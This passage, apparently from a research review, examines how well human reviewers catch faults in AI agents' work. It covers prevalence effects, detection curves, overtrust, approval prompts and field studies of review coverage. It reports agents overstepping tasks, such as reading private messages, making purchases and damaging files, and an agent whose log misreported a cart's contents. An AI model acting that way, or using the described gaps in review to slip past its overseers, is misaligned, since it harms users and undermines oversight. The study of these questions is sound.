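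*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler possibility, that people stop thinking about the task. The researchers analysed data from 60 people, who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Leaving mind wandering out of the statistical models made them fit the misses much worse, but leaving out the T's rarity made little difference.

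Dewis and colleagues conclude from most of their analyses that mind wandering accounts for most of the rarity effect. If so, rarity and inattention are largely one problem, and a long run of harmless prompts makes reviewers miss failures because it bores them. But the researchers didn't control whose mind wandered, and participants reported it themselves. Participants also searched for a letter, which is much easier to spot at a glance than a fault in a program. Even a fully attentive reviewer has to reason to find a fault.

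Older research on vigilance, or sustained watchfulness, also suggests that people find rare items less often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in those experiments appears briefly and vanishes, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a brief lapse in attention does no harm unless the reviewer clicks "approve" during it. Habitual clicking is therefore the more relevant danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it.

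*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automated guards that pass risky actions to a human reviewer, one sending five a day and the other five hundred. The second guard may be less safe than most people would assume, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. Each unnecessary request takes attention away from the dangerous ones. The argument is plausible, but its supporting results come from modelling, not tests on people, so they don't show how quickly a real reviewer's catch rate falls.

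Frequent prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. Those users had a catch rate of zero, an effect that can't be measured in an experiment where everyone has to answer the prompts.

Even so, sending people fewer prompts doesn't always help them catch more failures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, an AI model approved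 eight harmless actions by itself and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. The second group spent more time on each prompt (about 12 seconds, compared with eight) and more of its prompts were oversteps (70%, compared with 39%), but it blocked only 53.9% of the oversteps.

Yan's result doesn't refute the laboratory findings, because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone and 39% is far from rare. But it does suggest that people approve some actions for reasons other than inattention. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other actions.

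### How long a fault takes to find

An attentive reviewer still needs time. The detection curve in Lijo's model comes from Koopman's 1946 work on search theory, the mathematics of looking for something whose location is unknown. Suppose that a fault is present and that the reviewer has the same small chance of noticing it in every moment of checking, however long she has already looked. If finding it takes κ minutes on average, that chance is 1/κ per minute. The probability that she still hasn't found it after V minutes is then e^(−V/κ), which gives the catch rate:

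c = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

The table works this out for the invented organisation, again with Lijo's κ of five minutes.

| Minutes of checking per task | Catch rate | Faults stopped, out of 400 | Hours a month for 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 38 | 83 |
| 1 | 18.1% | 73 | 167 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 132 | 333 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 253 | 833 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 346 | 1,667 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 380 | 2,500 |

A reviewer finds 18% of the faults in the first minute of checking but only 3% in the tenth. The number of faults left halves every three and a half minutes. A reviewer who checks for κ minutes, the average time to find a fault, still misses 37% of the faults, because some take much longer than average to find.

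The five-minute figure was not measured, and κ must vary widely between kinds of work. A reviewer might spot a bad one-line command within seconds, while an error in a long financial model could take hours to find. A leader can't apply the table to her own staff without first measuring how many faults they find in a given time.

The curve also assumes that the reviewer will eventually find any fault, but some faults aren't visible in what she is looking at. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a permission prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and spending longer on the prompt won't help the reviewer unless she opens the script. Uninformative prompts of this kind contributed to 31 of the 290 damage reports.

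Lijo tested the curve's shape in October 2026 with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs that reported nine financial figures for three companies, and it could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. For each lookup limit, Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 25 drafts. The reviewer corrected 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which covered every line. The best-fitting curve gives 28%, 62% and 94%. Later lookups did add less than the first, but the match is rough, partly because the reviewer could finish this search.

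### Too much trust in the agent

A reviewer who thinks an agent is reliable has less reason to keep checking its work. Lijo's main experiment with the AI reviewer tested this by varying the error rate it was told to expect. Of the 40 drafts it reviewed, 12 contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected all 12 when it was told the true error rate of 30%. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the drafts and corrected only 3 of the 12 wrong figures (25%). The other nine got through, leaving errors in 22.5% of the briefs.

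The whole loss came from the AI reviewer checking less, since it corrected every error that its lookups exposed. Warning it to treat the stated 3% track record as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

These results come from one AI model whose instructions set the time lost at three minutes for a lookup and ten hours for an escaped error, so they aren't direct evidence about people. But the mechanism would apply to anyone who checks as the ideal reviewer in Lijo's mathematical model does. If that reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, she cuts her checking time by κ × ln 10, which is 11.5 minutes when κ is five minutes. Provided she had been checking for longer than that, ten times as many faults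 get through, even though her timesheet would seem to show an improvement.

The best-known evidence about people comes from an experiment, re-examined by Lijo, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Those who also received an overview of how to prompt the model took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Too much trust in GPT-4 could explain this pattern, but so could low stakes, since people in an experiment may not think the answer is worth more time. Lijo accepts that the published data can't separate the two explanations.

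Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) come closer to agent review in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, where they watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though the employees could inspect every step and take over the browser. During a pizza order, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

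In their later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A summary of the process made this worse, because steps that look sensible together can hide a mistake in one of them. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The test was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, if an organisation had asked its reviewers whether the new interface helped, they would probably have said it did.

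### Showing reviewers what an action will do

Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, possibly because plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that abstract plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the least. The rejection rates are only weak evidence that better information helps reviewers catch more failures.

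Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

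The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
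| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the action's effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which took them longer to read. The last step, linking, added no facts, yet people refused more unsafe requests in less time. If we treat the median times as V in the detection curve, κ falls from about 34 seconds with the log to about 23 with the linked version. But after statistical adjustment, the gain from linking was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. Linking also made no difference to violations that depended on several intermediate steps. People approved seven of 30 with each version.

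Even the volunteers given the shortest description refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Their only task was to approve or deny requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding study and saw only one dangerous command. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the rarity of unsafe requests, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often they appear.

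When unsafe requests are rare, a reviewer may also refuse many more harmless requests than unsafe ones. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe, a reviewer who sustained the best rates in the table would stop seven or eight of the ten and refuse about 140 harmless requests. A team under deadline wouldn't tolerate that for long, and she would probably start approving more requests, both safe and unsafe.

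Letting people set rules for an assistant can lead them to block fewer actions that overstep the task. A third group in Yan's study first chose whether the assistant could do things like spend money or delete files always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that overstepped the task. This group blocked 39.6% of such actions, compared with 59.6% for people who set no rules and were asked about every action. Yan didn't randomly assign everyone in this group, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control.

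### Assistance that points to the evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger result. It studied requests for default judgment, in which a court rules against someone who never responded to a claim. Before granting one in a debt case, court staff in Los Angeles have to check about 55 pages of documents against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends an answer for each requirement and highlights the passages supporting it. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students did 408 case reviews, half with the assistant and half without.

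Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The figures closest to a catch rate are the shares of defective cases that students rejected:

| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Rejected without the assistant | Rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Can be fixed by amending the claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

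Only the middle row shows a large change, from 11 cases to 17. The other two rows differ by one case each, so the study can't establish that the assistant raises the catch rate for the most serious defects. Much of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases, which reduces the work of review because staff must deal with every false alarm.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though some followed wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, the students and the assistant together were more accurate than either alone. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, contributed almost nothing beyond the classifier. The law students may have done better because they could check each recommendation against a highlighted passage. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involve searching many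 pages for a fact, where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding it.

The students were reviewing paperwork that people had filed, not an agent's output. They had up to ten minutes a case, compared with about four for court attorneys. They also had an explicit checklist and knew that they were in a study. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented the judgment, and the court had granted all six. Six cases are too few to estimate the court's catch rate precisely (even a true rate of 39% would produce no catches about one time in 20), but the unaided students' 73% is clearly a poor guide to it. An organisation that measures its reviewers under similarly favourable conditions should expect a lower rate in daily work.

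Reviewers may still miss rare failures even when they have better information. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of common targets and telling people whether they had found them, and it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for reviewing agents' work would be planting known faults among their outputs. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

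Adding a second reviewer costs more, and how much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss different faults. If each catches 60% of faults, together they catch 84% when their misses are independent, but still only 60% when they miss exactly the same faults.

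## Field studies: did failures rise when human review fell?

If reviewers catch even a modest share of faults, an organisation that reviews less should see more failures, unless something else catches those faults. Researchers have looked for such a rise in one company's records and on public GitHub, and Anthropic has compared harm in its users' sessions under two kinds of approval. The results are mixed. In every study, something besides the amount of human review also differed, so none isolates what the missing reviews would have caught.

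### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

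By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes as before without commenting. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

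Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they treat as essentially flat, but they put little weight on it because a more lenient reviewer also merges more. Reverts are more informative. They made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before, and that share didn't rise among developers who started using AI.

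The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes more often. In the seven days after merging an AI-labelled pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one of her other pull requests. But a busy developer opens more pull requests of every kind. He and colleagues therefore used new features as a placebo, meaning an outcome that faulty code shouldn't affect. Developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature after an AI-labelled change. The researchers put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. (Subtracting the two published figures gives 0.5 rather than 0.3, but all of these are tiny next to the 45.5% of pull requests that a fix followed within a week.)

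### Why flat reverts don't show that less review is harmless

Human review coverage fell by 21 percentage points while automated coverage rose by 65. The formula for escaped failures illustrates how easily the rise in automated coverage could hide the effect of the fall in human review. Suppose the company's human reviewers caught 60% of the faults in the changes they reviewed and chose which changes to review without regard to risk. At 89% coverage, 46.6% of faults would escape, and at 68% coverage, 59.2% would. The fall in human coverage alone would therefore raise escaped failures per change by 27%. But if the AI reviewer independently caught 31% of the faults in the changes it checked, its wider use would cancel that increase.

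The results would also look flat if the human reviewers had never caught much. If they caught only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, the same fall in coverage would raise escaped failures by only about 3%, far too little to show up in a revert rate. The explanation matters to a leader who plans to cut human review without adding an automated reviewer. Her cut would let many more failures through if the AI reviewer was making up for the lost human review, but few more if the human reviewers caught little.

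Reverts are also a coarse measure of failure. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change rather than repair it with another change or leave it alone. He and colleagues note that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that growth in the number of pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts. They estimate from their model that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, the average developer opens 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the revert rate falls even though the number of reverts rises.

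But the researchers also estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work they classified. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have needed more repair. The researchers can't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Part of the growth may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

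The placebo comparison is better evidence about AI-written code than about review. It compares AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, and after the mandate the two groups were almost equally likely to get a human review (a difference of 0.2 percentage points). Even a large effect of human review wouldn't show up in this comparison. The estimate is also not very precise, since a p-value of 0.78 on a difference of 0.3 points implies a margin of error of about two points either way. If 4% of changes were faulty enough to need a fix, a rise to 6% would fit within that margin.

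The company also did not assign review at random. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If it picked the safest ones, as Meta does with its risk score, the results understate the danger of dropping review elsewhere. But limited review capacity seems to have been at least part of the reason for the shift. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its work through careful review. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

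He and colleagues don't estimate how review affects failures. They describe the company's review trend without modelling it because it is a single series over time. They also say they can't rule out harm to quality. Their results do make a rapid collapse in quality unlikely, at least at a company with unlimited AI budgets, many new repositories and an automated reviewer on most changes.

### What happens to agents' changes after merging

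People are also reviewing less in some open-source projects. In AI research repositories, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group. Researchers have to follow changes after they merge to learn whether more faults got through, because a review rate alone doesn't measure that.

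Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later fixes to agents' pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. A candidate fix was a later pull request that merged within 30 days, was labelled a bug fix and edited at least one of the same substantive files. They then used an AI model to judge whether each candidate repaired the specific change the agent had made. A person checked a sample of the pairs the model accepted and found that 90% were genuine fixes.

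Of 4,505 agent-written changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix verified as a repair of the agent's specific change. Some of the unverified fixes may still have been related to the agent's change. This gap is another reason for caution about the follow-up measure in He and colleagues' study, which doesn't require the two pull requests to share a file.

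Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over a shorter period that covered both. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes were rare, agents' changes were also about 1.6 times as likely to need one.

Less frequent human review probably explains little of this gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the average project, 34.5% of agents' merged changes had no human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. If reviewers choose changes at random and catch 60% of the faults in them, that difference would raise escaped failures by only about 4%. The gap may instead arise because agents make more mistakes, take on different tasks or get less careful reviews. Agents may also fix small faults that would otherwise be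 ignored, because opening a fix takes them little effort. Of the verified fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the same agent.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts instead. The two measures rank the agents very differently:

| Author of the change | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
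| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | – | 11.5% |

Codex has the most fixes and the fewest reverts. Together, the five agents have a revert rate of about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for people. Agents look worse than people on fixes but better on reverts, so a leader's conclusion could depend on which measure they choose.

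Kraishan's revert rates probably include many false matches. The method searches the history of each pull request's most-changed file for commits whose messages look like reverts, so it may count commits that undid a different change to the same file. That could explain why these rates are higher than those of verified fixes. The comparison group is also imperfect, because the human changes come from 810 projects where agents were active too, while most of the agents' changes come from other projects. Kraishan acknowledges that users choose which agent to use for which tasks, so the rates reflect both code quality and task difficulty.

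In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used static analysis to check 1,210 Python bug fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. The analysis flagged new problems in 190 fixes (16%). Most of the problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated text or overly complex functions, but 48 problems were classed as bugs. These are warnings, not observed failures, and the study had no human-written fixes for comparison. The researchers say agents' changes are often merged with little or no human involvement, but they didn't measure how much review each change received.

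### More review can go with more failures

Of these studies of merged code, only the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues relates the amount of review to later outcomes. Across all projects together, agents' changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer review items (a count of recorded review activity). Within a project, however, changes with more review items were more likely to need a fix. A tenfold increase in review items was associated with 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, while time under review had no clear effect.

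Review probably didn't cause the extra fixes. Difficult changes attract more discussion and are more likely to contain faults. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, which supports this explanation. Similarly, an effective medical treatment can look harmful when sicker patients receive more of it.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A project merges 1,000 hard changes, 10% of them faulty before review, and 1,000 easy ones, 1% of them faulty before review. People review 90% of the hard changes and 10% of the easy ones. They catch 60% of the faults in the changes they review, and those faults are fixed before merging.

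| Invented figures | Changes | Faulty before review | Faults stopped | Escaped failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 900 hard, 100 easy | 91 | 55 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Not reviewed | 100 hard, 900 easy | 19 | 0 | 19 | 1.9% |

In this example, the reviewed changes fail almost twice as often as the others, yet ending review would double total failures, from 55 to 110. Comparing changes of equal difficulty would remove the distortion here, because there are only two levels of difficulty and both are visible. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues adjusted for the number of files in each change, but reviewers also respond to many things that a file count doesn't capture. Assigning review at random would solve this problem, because hard and easy changes would be equally likely to be reviewed.

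The pattern across projects could mislead in the opposite direction, because a project that reviews carefully may also have better tests, more experienced maintainers and clearer instructions for its agents, and any of these could reduce later fixes. Duma and colleagues also couldn't count reviews that left no record, which usually makes the effect of review look smaller than it is.

Kraishan reports human reviews and reverts for five agents but doesn't test whether the two are related. Copilot's changes got the most human attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews each, and people reverted them about twice as often as Codex's, which typically got one or two quick reviews. Five agents with different users and tasks are too few to show whether reviews and reverts are related, and the review records for Codex cover only 5.4% of its pull requests.

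Two other studies compare kinds of reviewer, but they measure outcomes that come before any failure. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that maintainers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They conclude that automated reviewers should not replace people. The merge rates are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be good. People may comment mainly on changes they already want, and a change that no person looks at may be abandoned. A reviewer who rejects faulty work also lowers the merge rate, so a low rate could reflect good review.

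Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, could better separate cause from selection because GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer across the site in February 2025. After projects adopted it, maintainers at first received many more pull requests and had more to review. People's pull requests then merged faster, while those from bot accounts took longer. Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed, but not whether the merged code failed. A similar study of failures would be more informative than most of the studies above, although it would still measure the effect of adding an automated reviewer rather than losing a human one.

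### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic compared harm in Claude Code sessions under human and automated approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious here means at least 7 on Anthropic's ten-point scale, such as the loss of production data. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level the company tested.

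These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but a leader needs to know the harm per session or per task. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in each mode or the share its systems flagged. In the invented figures below, each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 1% of manual sessions are flagged.

| Invented session counts and flagging rates | Flagged sessions | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Serious harm per 10,000 sessions |
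|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval, 1% flagged | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3 |
| Auto mode, 1% flagged | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Auto mode, 4% flagged | 4,000 | 96 | 9.6 |

In the last row, auto mode has a lower share of harm among flagged sessions but more harm per session overall. This happens whenever auto mode's flagging rate is more than 2.6 times the manual rate (6.3 divided by 2.4). If auto mode's flagging rate were lower than the manual rate, its advantage would be larger than in the published figures.

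Auto mode could plausibly have a higher flagging rate, because the agent can work for longer without interruption and so take more actions per session that could trigger a flag. Harm per session would then be a slightly unfair measure, since a longer session may get more work done. If the safety systems flag dangerous attempts that auto mode went on to block, the flagged group would also include many sessions in which no harm occurred. But an agent under automated approval may instead do fewer alarming things, because the classifier steers it away from them. The published data don't support any of these possibilities over the others, and they leave out harm in sessions that nobody flagged.

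Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so its users had chosen to turn it on. They may have been more experienced or worked in safer environments. Many users with manual approval had standing rules that let almost any command run without a prompt, so some of the harm in the manual group may have come from actions that no person approved.

Even a perfect version of this comparison wouldn't measure the effect of removing review, because auto mode replaces the user's check with a classifier's. The mode that bypasses permission prompts comes closer to no review, but Anthropic reports no harm figures for it. If sessions in that mode had less harm than manual sessions, that would suggest that human approval adds little, or that people bypass prompts mainly when the stakes are low.

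### Code review before agents

Software researchers studied whether thin review leads to more defects long before agents wrote code. In *The impact of code review coverage and code review participation*, McIntosh and three colleagues (2014) compared the components within each of three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They looked at each component's review coverage, how involved its reviewers were (participation), and how many defects people reported after release. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

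A follow-up study, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, found that reviewers' expertise was also linked to defects. The evidence seemed fairly consistent by 2021, when *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* concluded that product quality tends to improve when people review changes, and that active, experienced reviewers who know the project are associated with fewer defects after release.

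These results fit the idea that reviews do little good unless reviewers pay attention. But they describe components, not individual changes, so they don't measure how many failures each removed review adds. A neglected component may also have many defects for reasons unrelated to review, such as difficult code or a succession of occasional contributors.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, tested how far the link depended on the method. They reanalysed McIntosh's Qt data and applied the same approach to Google Chrome. The apparent influence of review varied between releases and depended on which other variables they included. Statistical models without review measures fitted the defects as well as models with them, or better. A component's earlier defects, its size and the pattern of authorship had the strongest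 relationships with later defects. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional measures.

They then used Bayesian networks, which map how variables depend on one another, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes merged without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. A file's history of defects could explain both the lack of discussion and the new defects.

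Code review may still prevent defects. Poor review may have caused some of the past defects, in which case adjusting for them hides part of review's effect. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data can show what happens when discussion is brief or a reviewer lacks expertise, but not much about what happens when changes go unreviewed. And if all components were reviewed about equally thoroughly, review could prevent many defects without explaining why one component has more than another.

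### The evidence side by side

| Study | Amount or kind of review | Outcome | Main confounder or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests; automated review rose from about 19% to 84% | Revert share slightly lower; follow-up fixes no more common than the placebo predicts | Automated review grew as human review shrank |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Time under review and review items for each agent-written change | Across projects, changes needing fixes had less review; within projects, they had more review items | Harder changes attract more review |
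| Kraishan | Review records for agents only, not related to reverts | Revert rates from 6.1% to 14.5% by agent; 11.5% for people | Agents work on different tasks and projects |
| Cynthia and colleagues | No measure | New static-analysis problems in 16% of agents' merged bug fixes | No human comparison; larger changes have more problems |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Comments from automated reviewers only, or from people only | 45.2% merged, compared with 68.4% | People may choose to review promising changes; merging isn't success |
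| Xu and colleagues | Arrival of an AI reviewer | More submissions; faster merging for people, slower for bots | The mix of contributions changed; no measure of failure |
| Anthropic | Manual or automated approval of actions | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions | Unknown flagging rates; users chose their mode |
| McIntosh | Coverage and participation in each component | Up to two more defects with low coverage, up to five with low participation | Troubled components may also get less review |
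| Krutauz and colleagues | Participation and expertise measures in Qt and Chrome | Review measures didn't improve the prediction of defects | Review measures overlap with size and past defects; Chrome reviews every change |

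## Studies that varied the amount of review on purpose

In the field studies, harder changes got more review, and automated checks increased as human review decreased. Researchers can avoid both problems by varying the amount of review themselves while keeping the work the same. They can run an agent once, save its answers and calculate which errors would have got through under each review rule. They can also randomly assign cases to more or less review and follow them until the failures appear. Both methods produce points on a curve of failures against review, and the slope between two points is the marginal failure rate.

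In the ideal experiment, real reviewers would check different shares of the same agent's work, and someone independent would count the remaining faults. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for AI agents. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of this design.

### Replaying an agent's work under different review rules

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a testing framework that Chatrath and colleagues at the company Scale AI released in September 2026, relies on saved runs. A typical question in their clinical audit is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states its confidence as a percentage. The test then goes as follows:

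1. The researchers run each of 16 agents on all 750 cases without review and record which answers were right.
2. They consider possible confidence thresholds. An answer at or above the threshold goes through, and an answer below it goes to a clinician.
3. On half of the cases, they look for the cheapest threshold (the one that needs the fewest reviews) that beats the reliability target by five percentage points. Reliability is the share of cases that end in a right answer.
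4. They fix that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reaches the target.

The held-out cases matter because a threshold tuned on one set of cases partly fits chance patterns in that set. Across the 16 agents and 31 targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed the final test, compared with 46% without the five-point margin. GLM-5.2 failed at a target of 76% even with the margin. Its threshold sent 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target.

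At this target, Claude Sonnet 5 needed review in 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 39.2%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's more informative statements of confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 would have stated more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two agents' accuracies of 72.5% and 72.8% probably understate the difference between them. Both figures come from the 375 cases that the researchers used to set the thresholds. On the other 375, adding up the published results for each kind of answer gives about 75% for Sonnet 5 and about 69% for GPT-5.4. The thresholds were already fixed by then, so this gap can't explain the difference in review, but GPT-5.4 may have been lucky on the first 375 cases.

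Sonnet 5 did not strictly need 29.6% either. A looser threshold, which the researchers had chosen for a 71% target, sent 12.0% of its cases to review, and its lower bound was already 78.3%. GPT-5.4 reached only 73.1% with a similar amount of review (12.5%). The published review figures therefore reflect a cautious selection rule, and less review could be enough.

An agent's confidence also has to be fine-grained to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values on the first half of the cases. The only threshold that met the requirement for the 76% target was the one that sent every case to a person, so the agent formally qualified without reducing human review.

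### Reliability plotted against review

When a clinician stops reviewing a case, the chance of a correct answer changes from the reviewer's success rate to the agent's. The marginal failure rate for any band of cases is the reviewer's rate minus the agent's. Chatrath and colleagues published results at three thresholds for each agent, enough to calculate this difference for Claude Opus 5, one of the most accurate agents in the test. The table starts with full review and reduces it in steps. The rates of extra failures, and the reliability figures for reviewers who are right 80% of the time, are calculated from the published results.

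| Share of cases reviewed | Reliability if reviewers are right 90% of the time | Extra failures per review withdrawn since the row above | Reliability if reviewers are right 80% of the time | Extra failures per review withdrawn since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | – | 80.0% | – |
| 37.9% | 87.1% | 0.05 | 83.3% | −0.05 |
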